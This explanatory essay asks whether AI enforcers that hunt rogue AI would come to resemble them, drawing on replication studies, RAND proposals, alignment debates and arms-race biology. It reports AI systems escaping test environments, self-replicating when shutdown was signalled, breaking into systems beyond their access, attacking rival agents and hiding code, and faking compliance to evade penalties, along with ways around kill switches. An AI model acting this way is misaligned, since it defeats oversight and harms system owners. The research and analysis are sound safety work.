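# Do AI systems that hunt rogue AI come to resemble it?

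## The claim that hunting rogue AI makes the hunters like their targets

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. If it can copy itself to other computers, switching off one machine leaves the other copies running, and some of them may differ from the original. A rogue AI lineage is a rogue AI together with the copies and modified copies descended from it. Some researchers have suggested using AI to fight such a lineage. An enforcer AI is an AI system that people deploy to find, contain or remove rogue AI.

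Convergence happens when two opponents become more alike because of their conflict. The worry is that a long fight would make enforcers resemble the rogue AI they hunt. A rogue lineage can act without asking anyone, hide, run on stolen computers and ignore the harm it does to third parties. An enforcer usually works under restraints, which are rules or built-in limits that bar it from actions its opponent can take. Each time a rogue copy escapes because of a restraint, the people in charge have a reason to loosen that restraint, and after enough rounds the two sides may differ little.

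Convergence is easy to confuse with an arms race, in which each side's improvements press the other to improve. Locks and lockpicks have improved against each other for centuries without coming to look more alike. Defenders of computers also control the machines, so they can patch them, cut them off from the network, or wipe and rebuild them. With those options, they may do best by fighting in a way their opponent cannot. Enforcers have not yet fought a long war against a rogue lineage, so the evidence has to come from older conflicts in biology, software and counterinsurgency, and from the first intrusions that AI systems have carried out.

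### Four traits and their signs

The claim concerns four traits: speed, stealth, the seizure of resources, and tolerance for collateral damage, meaning harm to people or systems other than the target. An auditor needs an observable sign of each trait, because otherwise almost any change in an enforcer could count as proof.

Speed suggests that an enforcer is becoming like its target when humans approve a smaller share of its consequential actions beforehand. A short time between detecting a rogue copy and acting against it is harmless in itself (spam filters act in milliseconds). Hiding from a target is also normal, since security teams already set up decoy machines to fool intruders. An enforcer becomes more like its target when it also hides from the owners of the machines it enters or from its own operators, for example by running under a false process name or leaving gaps in its logs.

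An auditor can detect resource seizure by comparing the processors, accounts and passwords an enforcer uses with those it was assigned. Any that it uses but was not assigned count as seized. The auditor can measure tolerance for collateral damage by counting how many uninvolved machines or services go down for each rogue copy removed, and checking whether the operators accept a higher number in the second year than in the first.

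### Break-ins, break-outs and escape

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. AI systems have already broken into computers they had no right to access, and they have already broken out of environments meant to hold them. Full escape, in which a system keeps running beyond its developer's reach, and infiltration from inside an organisation were both still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October 2026.

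The best-known breakout came in July 2026, when an OpenAI system left its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that some of its models had also entered real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic explained that it had told its model, Claude, that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

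Sceptics emphasize details like these. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), the computer scientist Vishal Misra said that the agents had done what their developers trained them to do, in test environments with very lax security. The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade called the Hugging Face hack negligence. They have a point about motive, since the agents were pursuing goals that people had set. But an enforcer would have to deal with a break-in whatever the motive.

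A break-out would become an escape if the AI system no longer depended on its developer's hardware. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, described to the Associated Press how this could happen. The system could arrange to run on a cloud provider's machines, either paying its own bill or running without the knowledge of the people who pay. Its developer could then no longer unplug it, and it could go on to hack more hardware or find more money.

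The distance may be shorter inside AI companies. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments there. The finding concerns what models could do. The company could also shut down a rogue deployment on its own servers once someone noticed it.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

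An escaped AI must be able to copy itself to start a lineage, and researchers have been measuring that ability since before the summer's incidents. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of tests that splits autonomous replication into obtaining resources, smuggling out a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), setting up a copy on other hardware, and keeping that copy running for a long time. They tested five leading models of the time on 86 tasks. The models completed many of the components, but the team judged that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

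Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested all the steps of self-replication together in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They connected each of 32 language models, most of them free to download, to a program that let it plan, type commands and read the results. The models ranged from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters, a rough measure of size. The researchers told each system to replicate itself but not how to do it. To succeed, it had to gain access to a second machine, move its code and weights there, install any missing software and start a copy that answered requests and ran independently of the original.

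Of the 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The success rate rose with size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. In further scenarios, the team recorded some systems copying themselves without being explicitly told to, after finding signs of a coming shutdown.

It is easy to read too much into these results, because the second machine was a container on the researchers' own server that the system was allowed to use. The system didn't have to break through a stranger's defences or pay for the machine. Later Fudan experiments removed some of this help. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that, with a little prompting, models hacked into remote systems and copied themselves there to gain more resources.

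In the most recent study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could spread across devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they combined them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026, and small replicators to become possible soon after. Such replicators might take days to double in number, but they would have no central point to shut off.

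The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes critics' objections that the tests were simplified and that the controlling model ran on another computer. If the model ran elsewhere, no self-sufficient copy has taken over the device, which is a good reason not to call the experiments a demonstration of self-replication. This objection weakens the forecast less, because the forecast rests on how quickly small models have been improving.

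Some lineages might not carry model weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that queries a language model hosted elsewhere. Copying the text files is enough to reproduce the agent. A changed line in one of those files would pass to the next copy, which is why the post warns that evolution could quickly make the threat worse. Because they don't carry their own model, these agents depend on outside resources, and a company that supplies the language model can refuse to serve them if it can recognise them.

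By early December 2026, no known public report had described a rogue AI lineage surviving in the wild. This is limited reassurance, because people would be slowest to report a stealthy lineage, and Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. Anthropic's advice, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), is to harden systems but also to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay". If they are, hunting them would be permanent work, which would give the hunters time to become like their targets.

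### The AI Leviathan

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes an early case for policing AI with AI. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea of a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which weaker members of a human group band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Hendrycks proposes that many AI systems, with human help, similarly cooperate to stop any one system from seizing too much power. He calls this collective an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's image of a body with a monopoly on legitimate force, and considers it the best protection against an AI that is already malicious. The proposal is broader than a dedicated hunter, such as the "hunter/killer AI" in a later RAND proposal, but both rely on AI systems to use force against other AI systems.

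Hendrycks acknowledges several problems with a Leviathan. It works only while no single member is stronger than all the others combined, and power tends to concentrate. Its members might collude against humans, which would be worse the better they are at cooperating. It also replaces the risk of one bad agent with the risk that the whole system fails together. Even a well-run Leviathan might lack an effective way to destroy an AI with few weaknesses.

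Hendrycks wants humans to stay in the arrangement so that the AI systems cannot act entirely on their own. But he expects the systems to work more efficiently without humans, so any rule that keeps humans involved is an artificial burden. Competition would then favour systems that find a way around the rule, a further risk and the one that bears most directly on convergence. On this account, an enforcer's restraints are always under pressure, even if its designers meant them sincerely.

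Hendrycks calls the far end of that process fitness convergence, where fitness means success at lasting and spreading. Suppose that some AI systems can edit their own code, including the part that sets their goals. A system that gives up some of its spread for anything else, such as human welfare, will tend to lose out to one that gives up nothing. Over many generations, the survivors come to value only their own spread. If enforcers and rogues both went through this, they would end up alike in the most dangerous respect, however they started.

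The argument applies only if the systems vary, pass on their variations, and last or disappear according to how well they spread themselves. Rogue lineages could meet all three conditions. An enforcer fails at least the last one if only its developer can change its goals or copy it. Whether the argument applies to such an enforcer then depends on how firmly the developer keeps those two powers during a conflict.

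### Four routes to likeness

*Selection* is change in a population that happens because some variants last longer or are copied more than others. An agency might run two hundred versions of an enforcer and each month copy the ones that removed the most rogue software. A version that sometimes enters machines without permission would have more options than one that never does, and would probably score better. Hendrycks makes the same point about companies whose AI follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". The agency could also score its enforcers on damage to bystanders, which would push the population the other way, but it would then have to watch for versions that merely conceal the damage. Hendrycks's example of such concealment is Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road.

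*Imitation* is the deliberate copying of an opponent's methods by an enforcer or by the people who design or command it. It doesn't require a population, and it can happen in an afternoon when an engineer reads the logs of a rogue copy that escaped and builds the same trick into the enforcer's next update. People can also copy selectively. They might copy a rogue's way of finding vulnerable machines but still forbid the enforcer to break into them.

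*Removal of restraints* means letting an enforcer do things it could already do. For example, it may have been able to take over a hospital's server all along, and one day its operators allow it to. Hendrycks describes how this can happen gradually, as people check an AI system's work carefully at first and then drop the checks after months without a mistake. He also describes a wartime case in which commanders believe they face a 10% chance of losing control of their AI if they give it more freedom, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they don't. If they consider defeat as bad as losing control, they will give it more freedom. That choice depends mostly on the belief that defeat is otherwise certain. Defenders who can disconnect and rebuild their own machines rarely face certain defeat, so they often have reason to choose differently.

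The most literal way for an enforcer to come to resemble a rogue AI is to take over the rogue's tools and resources. An enforcer that captures intrusion tools, stolen passwords or a network of hijacked devices can use them itself. But a hijacked television box still belongs to its owner, so an enforcer that keeps running on it has seized a resource, even if it took the box from a rogue AI.

An enforcer can change by imitating its opponent, having its restraints removed or taking over its opponent's parts, even if its developer trains it centrally and it never reproduces.

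### Methods, purposes and a test

In convergence of methods, the enforcer acts like its target but keeps its own purpose, like a police officer who goes undercover in a gang and still means to make arrests. In convergence of purposes, the enforcer comes to pursue survival, growth or power for its own sake, as its target does. The two can look the same during the fight, and the difference shows when no targets remain or the operators order a stop. An enforcer that has changed only its methods then stands down and gives up the machines it holds, while one whose purpose has changed finds reasons to keep them.

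In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, AI agents turned to malicious methods on their own. The company started three instances of Claude on separate virtual machines and told each to rewrite the same shared program in a different programming language, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Nobody told the agents about one another. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* reports that within four hours of running into conflicting changes, they had written self-replicating malware to use against their rivals. They also disabled user accounts, killed the other agents' processes and tried to hide their malicious code.

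The agents used stealth and something close to resource seizure, although their assigned job was still routine programming and no one had retrained them. The experiment suggests that an enforcer might not need years of conflict to pick up a rogue's methods if its permissions don't prevent it. It does not show convergence, because the opponents were copies of one model and so were alike from the start.

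A resemblance counts as convergence only if the trait was absent before the conflict, the conflict caused it, and general technical progress would not have produced it anyway. The Fudan experiments show why the first two conditions matter. Pan and colleagues saw some of their systems kill conflicting processes while trying to copy themselves, although the main test included no opponent. An enforcer that kills a bystander's process to free up memory may not have learned to do so from the rogue it is chasing. It may be doing what capable agents sometimes do when something blocks their task.

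Speed most often fails on the third question. AI systems in general get faster as chips and software improve, so an enforcer that reacts in half the time it needed a year earlier may not have changed because of its enemy. It should be compared with similar AI systems that don't hunt rogue AI. If those have sped up just as much, the conflict doesn't explain the change. The conflict is a much more likely cause when only the enforcer's operators have stopped requiring human approval before it acts.

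## RAND's hunter/killer AI and the case for matching a rogue's freedom

The argument that an enforcer might need as much freedom as its target appears most plainly in a paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The paper covers three options: detonating nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground, shutting down the internet, and releasing AI tools against the rogue.

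Vermeer wanted options with global reach, so he left out local measures such as dividing networks into separate segments or cutting the power to data centres. Those measures make up much of the advantage a defender gets from owning the systems it defends. The AI tools in the paper therefore have to fight rogue AI on other people's machines, where an enforcer has the most reason to behave like an intruder.

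The AI tools also look mild next to the other two options. Vermeer estimates that exposing an area the size of the contiguous United States to a strong electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear detonations, and buildings might still shield many computers. An internet shutdown would disrupt essential services, and a capable AI might find other routes. Someone choosing among the three would probably accept considerable damage from an AI tool. Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work than the alternatives, though highly speculative.

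### What the two tools would need

Vermeer credits the idea of digital vermin to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. The vermin would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power so that the rogue AI couldn't have it. Vermeer compares this to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem that another new species is taking over. A hunter/killer AI would also spread, but it would look for the rogue AI on each machine and remove it.

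| Requirement | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can break into new systems and stay there | Yes | Yes | Vermeer assumes so |
| Can adapt well enough to compete with its opponent | Yes, by modifying themselves | Yes | Vermeer assumes so |
| Answers to humans | Ideally, through a kill switch | Yes, through human control or shared aims | No, by definition |

Vermeer takes the rogue's abilities as evidence that the first requirement is practical, since nobody would consider releasing such tools unless a rogue AI with the same ability already existed. Even so, a government might fail to build its own version in time. The tools and their target differ only in the last row.

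Vermin would seize resources from the day of their release, and the owner of a slow laptop would lose the same processing power whether the vermin or the rogue AI were using it. This likeness could develop without a long conflict because designers would copy the rogue's methods in advance, expecting to need them, much as programmers have written self-spreading software to fight other self-spreading software.

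Vermeer introduces both designs as "tool AI", meaning narrow models whose developers have removed or restricted their ability to act on their own. Vermin seem unlikely to stay within that description, because Vermeer also expects their success to depend on how quickly they can modify themselves, evolve and evade the rogue's countermeasures.

### The optional kill switch

A kill switch would let people stop the vermin after the crisis. Vermeer treats it as optional because stopping the rogue AI might matter so much that recovery would be secondary, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against the vermin. The second reason is harder to dismiss, because anyone who gains control of an effective switch can use it.

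By contrast, AI companies are already building emergency brakes for dangerous AI systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), although researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. Digital vermin would be such a system, because the skills they would need to survive a powerful AI's attempts to delete them would also help them survive human attempts.

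Evolution could also disable the switch. Suppose ten thousand copies modify themselves as they spread, and a change in one of them happens to break its switch. When the operators press the switch, the other copies stop, but that copy keeps running and can spread to the thousands of computers the others occupied. Hendrycks's argument about natural selection would therefore apply to the vermin.

Distinguishing methods from purposes is not very reassuring here, because the vermin's assigned job is to grow and consume computing power. While the rogue AI is active, their growth helps the defenders. If the vermin keep growing after the last rogue copy disappears, the defenders have released a second rogue lineage. Vermeer recognises this danger and says that success requires an AI tool that can defeat the rogue "without becoming a secondary problem".

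### Why a controlled hunter might lose

Vermeer requires the hunter/killer AI to be under human control or "effectively" aligned, meaning that it reliably shares human aims. But Vermeer doubts that such a hunter could also be good enough to win, and suggests that the two requirements may be mutually exclusive. A hunter without the rogue's independence might be unable to compete with it. Defenders could add a second AI as a guardrail to watch the hunter, but a guardrail that prevents misbehavior might also prevent the hunter from winning.

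Restraints on a hunter could let a rogue escape. Suppose a hunter finds a rogue copy on a foreign shipping company's server and asks its own operators for permission to enter. They call a lawyer, the lawyer calls the company, and by the time everyone agrees, the copy has moved to three other servers. After several such failures, the operators might authorise entry in advance, and later stop telling the servers' owners.

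Vermeer presents the conflict between control and effectiveness as a possibility, but gives no experiment or calculation to show how much a given restraint would reduce the hunter's ability. The size of that reduction matters a great deal. If approval delays the hunter by a minute and the rogue AI needs a day to move, the hunter can wait for approval and still act in time.

Vermeer's wording also allows for a hunter that humans don't control but that shares their aims. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, considers that possibility for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broad, human-like abilities. He argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because humans wouldn't trust them enough. One extreme remedy he discusses is defending the world with friendly AGIs that aren't corrigible, meaning they don't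 accept human correction or shutdown.

A hunter of that kind would have all of a rogue's freedom. Its designers would rely entirely on having given it the right purpose, and they could no longer test that purpose by ordering it to stop, because they would have built it to be able to refuse.

### Data centres and legal access

Vermeer also says that a controlled hunter could have whole data centres to itself, whereas a rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices and overcome their defences. If an AI system's ability depends on its computing power, this advantage could make up for the hunter's restraints and let it win.

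Computing power could substitute for freedom in several ways. The enforcer could study captured copies of the rogue AI, rehearse an operation on a model of the network, and prepare a dozen plans for its operators to choose from. The advantage would be greatest against the small replicators that Zhou and Freeman studied, because those running on household devices have to use models that make more mistakes. It would shrink if the rogue AI rented cloud servers or took over a data centre. Extra computing power also does little about delays that come from people, such as a hospital administrator not answering the phone at night.

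The order in which governments use their options also matters. Vermeer imagines sending in AI tools first, then shutting down parts of the internet, and using electromagnetic pulses only as a last resort. But a shutdown could cut the enforcer off from its targets, and the pulses might be aimed mainly at large computing facilities. A government that escalated this far could destroy the one advantage that had let it restrain its enforcer.

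The online essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes a similar comparison of legal constraints. A rogue AI can spread to any server it can hack and pay people with stolen money, while a defensive AI has to respect the law because its human operators are liable for what it does. But the defender may have lawful access to money and staff, public credibility, and the cooperation of the authorities. For example, it might get into a server with the owner's help faster than an intruder could break in.

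An enforcer's freedom would depend partly on who ran it. The essay suggests that an AI security company could do little outside its clients' servers, and an AI police force could act only within its own country and after a crime. An AI army or secret service could go further, but might start a wider conflict if a foreign government found out. Legislators could relax the rules, but the essay warns that the relaxed rules might themselves be a threat.

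The essay also describes how one exception could escalate if the public reacted so strongly to a powerful AI breaking the law that the AI could continue only by taking over the world itself. The enforcer would then need power to keep its freedom to hunt. This is one way an AI that adopts a rogue's methods could come to share its purposes.

### Copying a strategy and keeping one's values

In some board games, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same strategy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) after this argument. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount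 of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

If the assumption holds, defenders can match a rogue AI's methods while keeping their original purposes. Christiano explained in the comments that he intended the assumption as a premise for other arguments. Wei Dai, who raised most of the objections there, thought it made more sense as a goal for researchers to work toward, and Christiano agreed that the goal deserved a better name of its own.

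Christiano himself listed many ways the assumption could fail. The most prominent is that alignment may be too hard, in which case humans have no trustworthy AI to carry out the strategy they have copied. Other failures arise because humans want more than influence. They also want to stay alive and to stay in contact with the rest of the world without losing their sanity, so an opponent can attack them in ways they can't return. An opponent could also bargain by threatening to destroy things they value.

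The board-game proof holds only when one player's gain is the other's loss, but in a fight over the world's computers both sides can lose. Suppose a rogue AI can run on its own solar panels and threatens to black out a city unless the hunters withdraw. Because the hunters' job is to keep the city's power on, they gain nothing by making the same threat and could make it only by caring less about the city.

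In the discussion, Christiano added another failure, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A government that panicked and released a poorly tested hunter would fit this description.

Wei Dai's main objection was that a corrigible AI respects human wishes even when they are mistaken. It will therefore do worse than an AI that works out what people really need and pursues it with all its ability, especially if unaligned AI systems are ready to exploit human errors. One such error is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which people then can't copy. Wei Dai concluded that corrigibility is fundamentally in tension with long-term success, which is close to Vermeer's worry about the hunter/killer AI.

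Christiano replied that following people's short-term preferences need not mean following narrow instructions, because a person could ask an AI to acquire flexible influence and make sure the person stays in control of it. Wei Dai objected that Christiano seemed to use a narrow sense of "short-term preferences" to argue that the AI would be safe and a broad sense to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection, and that the narrower systems in his earlier writing were steps in training a more capable one. Another commenter, riceissa, then listed six ways a preference could be "short" or "long", and both riceissa and Wei Dai remained confused about some of what Christiano meant.

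For example, an enforcer's operators could order it to remove one rogue copy from one server, and they could check whether it had done so. They could also order it to keep them in a position to win the whole conflict. The second order lets the enforcer respond to moves its operators wouldn't have thought of, but they can't easily tell whether each step serves the order. Christiano's reply helps an enforcer only if someone has solved this checking problem.

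Defenders could copy some of a rogue's traits more safely than others:

- **Speed** is fairly safe to copy when the enforcer is isolating machines that the defenders own, because they can approve that kind of action in advance and reverse it later. It is riskier on other people's machines, where a wrong decision may be hard to undo.
- **Stealth** is safe to copy as long as the enforcer hides only from its target.
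- **Resource seizure** has a lawful equivalent. Defenders can buy or borrow computing power, which is an analogous strategy in Christiano's sense.
- **Tolerance for collateral damage** is the hardest to copy without giving up what the defenders are protecting. They may accept some harm to prevent more, but a rogue AI that cares nothing for bystanders will always be able to go further.

### How penalties change the hunted

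The discussion so far has treated the rogue AI as fixed while its hunters change. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the MIT Sloan School of Management model mathematically how pressure from humans could change AI systems. In their model, humans penalise AI systems that seem to put their own copying ahead of human interests. The penalty, π, is the fraction of its new copies that such a system loses. Humans misjudge a system with probability ε.

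The model has four types of AI, and each type passes its behaviour on to its copies. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what it could achieve with no losses or penalties. In this example, helping humans reduces a compliant system's copies by 10% (c = 0.10), faking compliance reduces a system's copies by 15% (c_D = 0.15), and escaping reduces them by 20% (c_E = 0.20). Humans misjudge 10% of cases (ε = 0.10).

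| Type | Behaviour | Growth | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts its own copying first and risks the penalty | 1 − (1 − ε)π | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | Really does help humans | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Display | Remains self-directed but pays to look compliant | 1 − c_D | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| Escape | Pays to copy itself outside the channels humans control | 1 − c_E | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

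Lo and Zhao's Proposition 7 gives the range of penalties for which compliance wins. To outgrow self-direction, it needs a penalty above a lower bound:

c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

To outgrow both display and escape, it needs a penalty below an upper bound, where min(c_D, c_E) is the cheaper of the two ways to evade:

(min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c))

With the numbers above, the lower bound is 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123, and the upper bound is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. A penalty of 0.3 falls between them, so compliance grows fastest. At 0.9, display grows fastest. Fakers and escapers are never penalized, but a compliant system is penalized whenever humans misjudge it, so a very large penalty puts compliance at a disadvantage.

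Above the upper bound, display or escape wins, whichever involves the smaller loss. If the loss from escaping were only 12% in this example, the upper bound would fall to about 0.222, and escape would win above it. If either form of evasion involved a smaller loss than real compliance, no penalty could make compliance win.

Under the formula, compliance also depends heavily on accuracy. If humans halved their error rate to 5%, the upper bound would rise above 1, and even the maximum penalty would narrowly favour compliance (0.855 to 0.850). If they doubled it to 20%, only penalties between about 0.161 and 0.278 would favour compliance. An accurate hunter can therefore be harsh without undermining compliance, but often killing harmless AI systems in effect teaches the rest that good behaviour doesn't protect them.

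The penalties in the model are restrictions on deployment, computing power and training. An enforcer could also pursue systems that had already escaped, which would make escape less attractive. Where escape was the more attractive form of evasion, this would leave more room for compliance. In the main example, faking is already more attractive than escape, so more pursuit would not change the upper bound.

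Lo and Zhao caution that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows the real costs. They point to a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that shows a similar effect. When researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong training pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop.

If the targets looked innocent, the hunters would have to search more machines and act on weaker evidence. If this raised their error rate, the range of penalties that favoured compliance would shrink further. Harsh hunting could therefore make rogue AIs stealthier, which would then seem to justify loosening the hunters' restraints.

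Lo and Zhao also examine what happens after humans lose control over which AI systems get copied. Suppose being helpful reduces a system's copies by 5% in each generation and brings no offsetting benefit. After 50 generations, the ratio of helpful systems to self-directed ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value. The same arithmetic could apply to digital vermin without a kill switch, if a restraint slowed their copying.

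### What players chose in the Robot Insurgency exercise

People would decide, at least at first, how much freedom to give an enforcer, and RAND has rehearsed a crisis in which they might have to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to the president. About a third of the 50 or so participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

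The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

In all four runs, the players then wanted to attack the rogue agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues record these as options the players discussed, so the exercise shows how quickly a group can begin to consider a pulse weapon, but not that anyone would have ordered its use. The players also reported that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

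Much of what the players wanted would have used the defenders' home advantage, including ways to shut down infected machines, disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it, and restore essential services from backups. A government that relied on such measures would become less like its opponent in at least some respects. At least some players in every run also argued that the country would need AI for cyberdefence. But Smith and colleagues say the players were thinking of defences against AI-enabled attacks in general, and the report doesn't describe them choosing anything like a hunter/killer AI.

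The players accepted that their emergency measures would have serious social and economic effects, and asked for estimates of how serious. They wanted shutdown plans that would avoid catastrophic harm to US residents, but the report gives no figure for how much harm they would accept. In two of the runs, they discussed how building shutdown switches into large numbers of products would affect security and civil rights.

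The players disagreed most clearly about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to help by destroying robots and other connected machines that could pose a risk. Others replied that this would be vigilantism, and that people might destroy equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Two groups discussed the matter, and neither reached agreement. Players also suggested that the government write rules of engagement for fighting an autonomous AI before it had to fight one.

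## When biological rivals grow alike and when they do not

No government has yet had to write such rules for a real hunt, but living things have hunted and evaded one another for hundreds of millions of years, and biologists can check whether the rivals ended up alike. Whether they did depends mostly on whether both sides improved the same trait.

### Arms races and their endings

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) set out the standard theory. An adaptation in one lineage can change which variants do best in another. If owls evolve better hearing, quiet mice survive more often than noisy ones. As the mice become quieter, only owls with still better hearing eat well. This mutual pressure can lead to runaway escalation.

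Dawkins and Krebs classified arms races by whether they are symmetric or asymmetric, and by whether they take place between species or within one. In a symmetric race, both sides are trying to do the same thing, as when neighbouring trees grow taller to escape each other's shade. In an asymmetric race, they are trying to do different things, as when one company builds a missile and another builds a device to jam it.

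| | Between species | Within one species |
|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric** | Species that compete for the same resource | Males that compete for mates |
| **Asymmetric** | Cuckoos and the birds they trick into raising their chicks | Queen ants and workers, over how the colony invests in its young |

Dawkins and Krebs thought arms races between species that compete for the same resource were unlikely to matter much, because such species tend to diverge rather than grow alike. Two kinds of finch that eat the same seeds, for example, can both do better if one shifts to larger seeds. Members of the same species have less room to diverge, since they start from the same design and need the same things.

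The digital vermin in the RAND proposal would be in a symmetric race with a rogue AI, because both would need processing power. If they diverged as competing finches do, the vermin might end up on phones and the rogue AI on servers. A hunter/killer AI would be in an asymmetric race, because it would be searching for a rogue AI that is trying to hide.

An asymmetric race can still make rivals alike in one respect when the same trait helps both. A cheetah and an antelope want opposite outcomes from a chase, but both can improve their chances by running faster. The race between poisonous newts and the snakes that eat them is also asymmetric, but the snakes need resistance to the poison and would gain nothing from being poisonous to newts.

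Dawkins and Krebs describe four possible outcomes of an evolutionary arms race. One side may drive the other extinct. One side may reach its best possible design and keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle on designs that no small change would improve, as flowers and bees seem to have done. Or the two sides may keep cycling through adaptations without ever settling.

The last possibility would be the most worrying for people who run enforcers, because they would never have a quiet period in which to restore the restraints they had lifted. After a rival goes extinct, natural selection tends to remove traits that are a burden to maintain and no longer have a use. But an enforcer that its developer trains and copies would keep its extra powers until someone removed them.

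An evolutionary race usually stops before either side reaches its physical limits, because resources put into one trait are not available for others. Dawkins (2024), in *Richard Dawkins on reverse engineering evolution’s optimal beauty*, gives the example of an antelope that could outrun every lion if it put enough into its leg muscles. It would then have less to put into milk, and slightly slower antelopes would raise more young. Rivals with different demands on their bodies can therefore stop at different points, even when they compete on the same trait.

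### Running for life and running for dinner

Dawkins and Krebs also asked which side should be ahead. They took their answer from Aesop's fable in which a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A rabbit that loses the race leaves no more offspring, while a fox that loses may still breed, so selection should be stronger on the rabbit. They called this the life-dinner principle.

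The principle seems to apply well to a rogue AI copy and the enforcer pursuing it. If the enforcer succeeds, the copy is gone, but an enforcer that fails goes on to the next target. The rogue lineage should therefore improve faster than the enforcer.

But biologists repeated the life-dinner principle for 45 years without testing whether it followed mathematically. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, built two models to find out. They compared it with the rare-enemy principle, which Dawkins proposed a few years after the life-dinner principle. If foxes are scarce, most rabbits never meet one, so skill at escaping foxes makes little difference to how long a rabbit lives, while every fox has to deal with rabbits all the time.

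In the first model, each animal has a background death rate, μx for prey and μy for predators. There are Nx prey and Ny predators. Each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time, and a fraction *p* of them succeed. The death rates are then:

- for prey, μx + a·p·(Ny/Nx)
- for predators, μy + b/(a·p)

The number *b* measures how sensitive predators are to hunger. A predator that rarely succeeds has a small a·p, so its risk of starving is high. McLean and colleagues treated fitness as length of life and asked how much a small change in *p* would lengthen it on each side. Selection turns out to be stronger on the prey only if

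b < (a·p)² · (Ny/Nx) · (μy/μx)

Suppose each predator attacks once per unit of time and succeeds half the time, with b = 0.1 and both background death rates equal to 1. With one prey animal per predator, the right-hand side is 0.25, and selection on the prey is twice as strong as on the predators. With ten prey animals per predator, the right-hand side falls to 0.025, and selection on the prey is less than a third as strong as on the predators, even though each encounter is just as deadly.

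Since prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, the life-dinner principle may fail more often than it holds. McLean and colleagues cite food-web studies that found that the traits animals use to catch food typically evolve much faster than the traits that protect them from being eaten.

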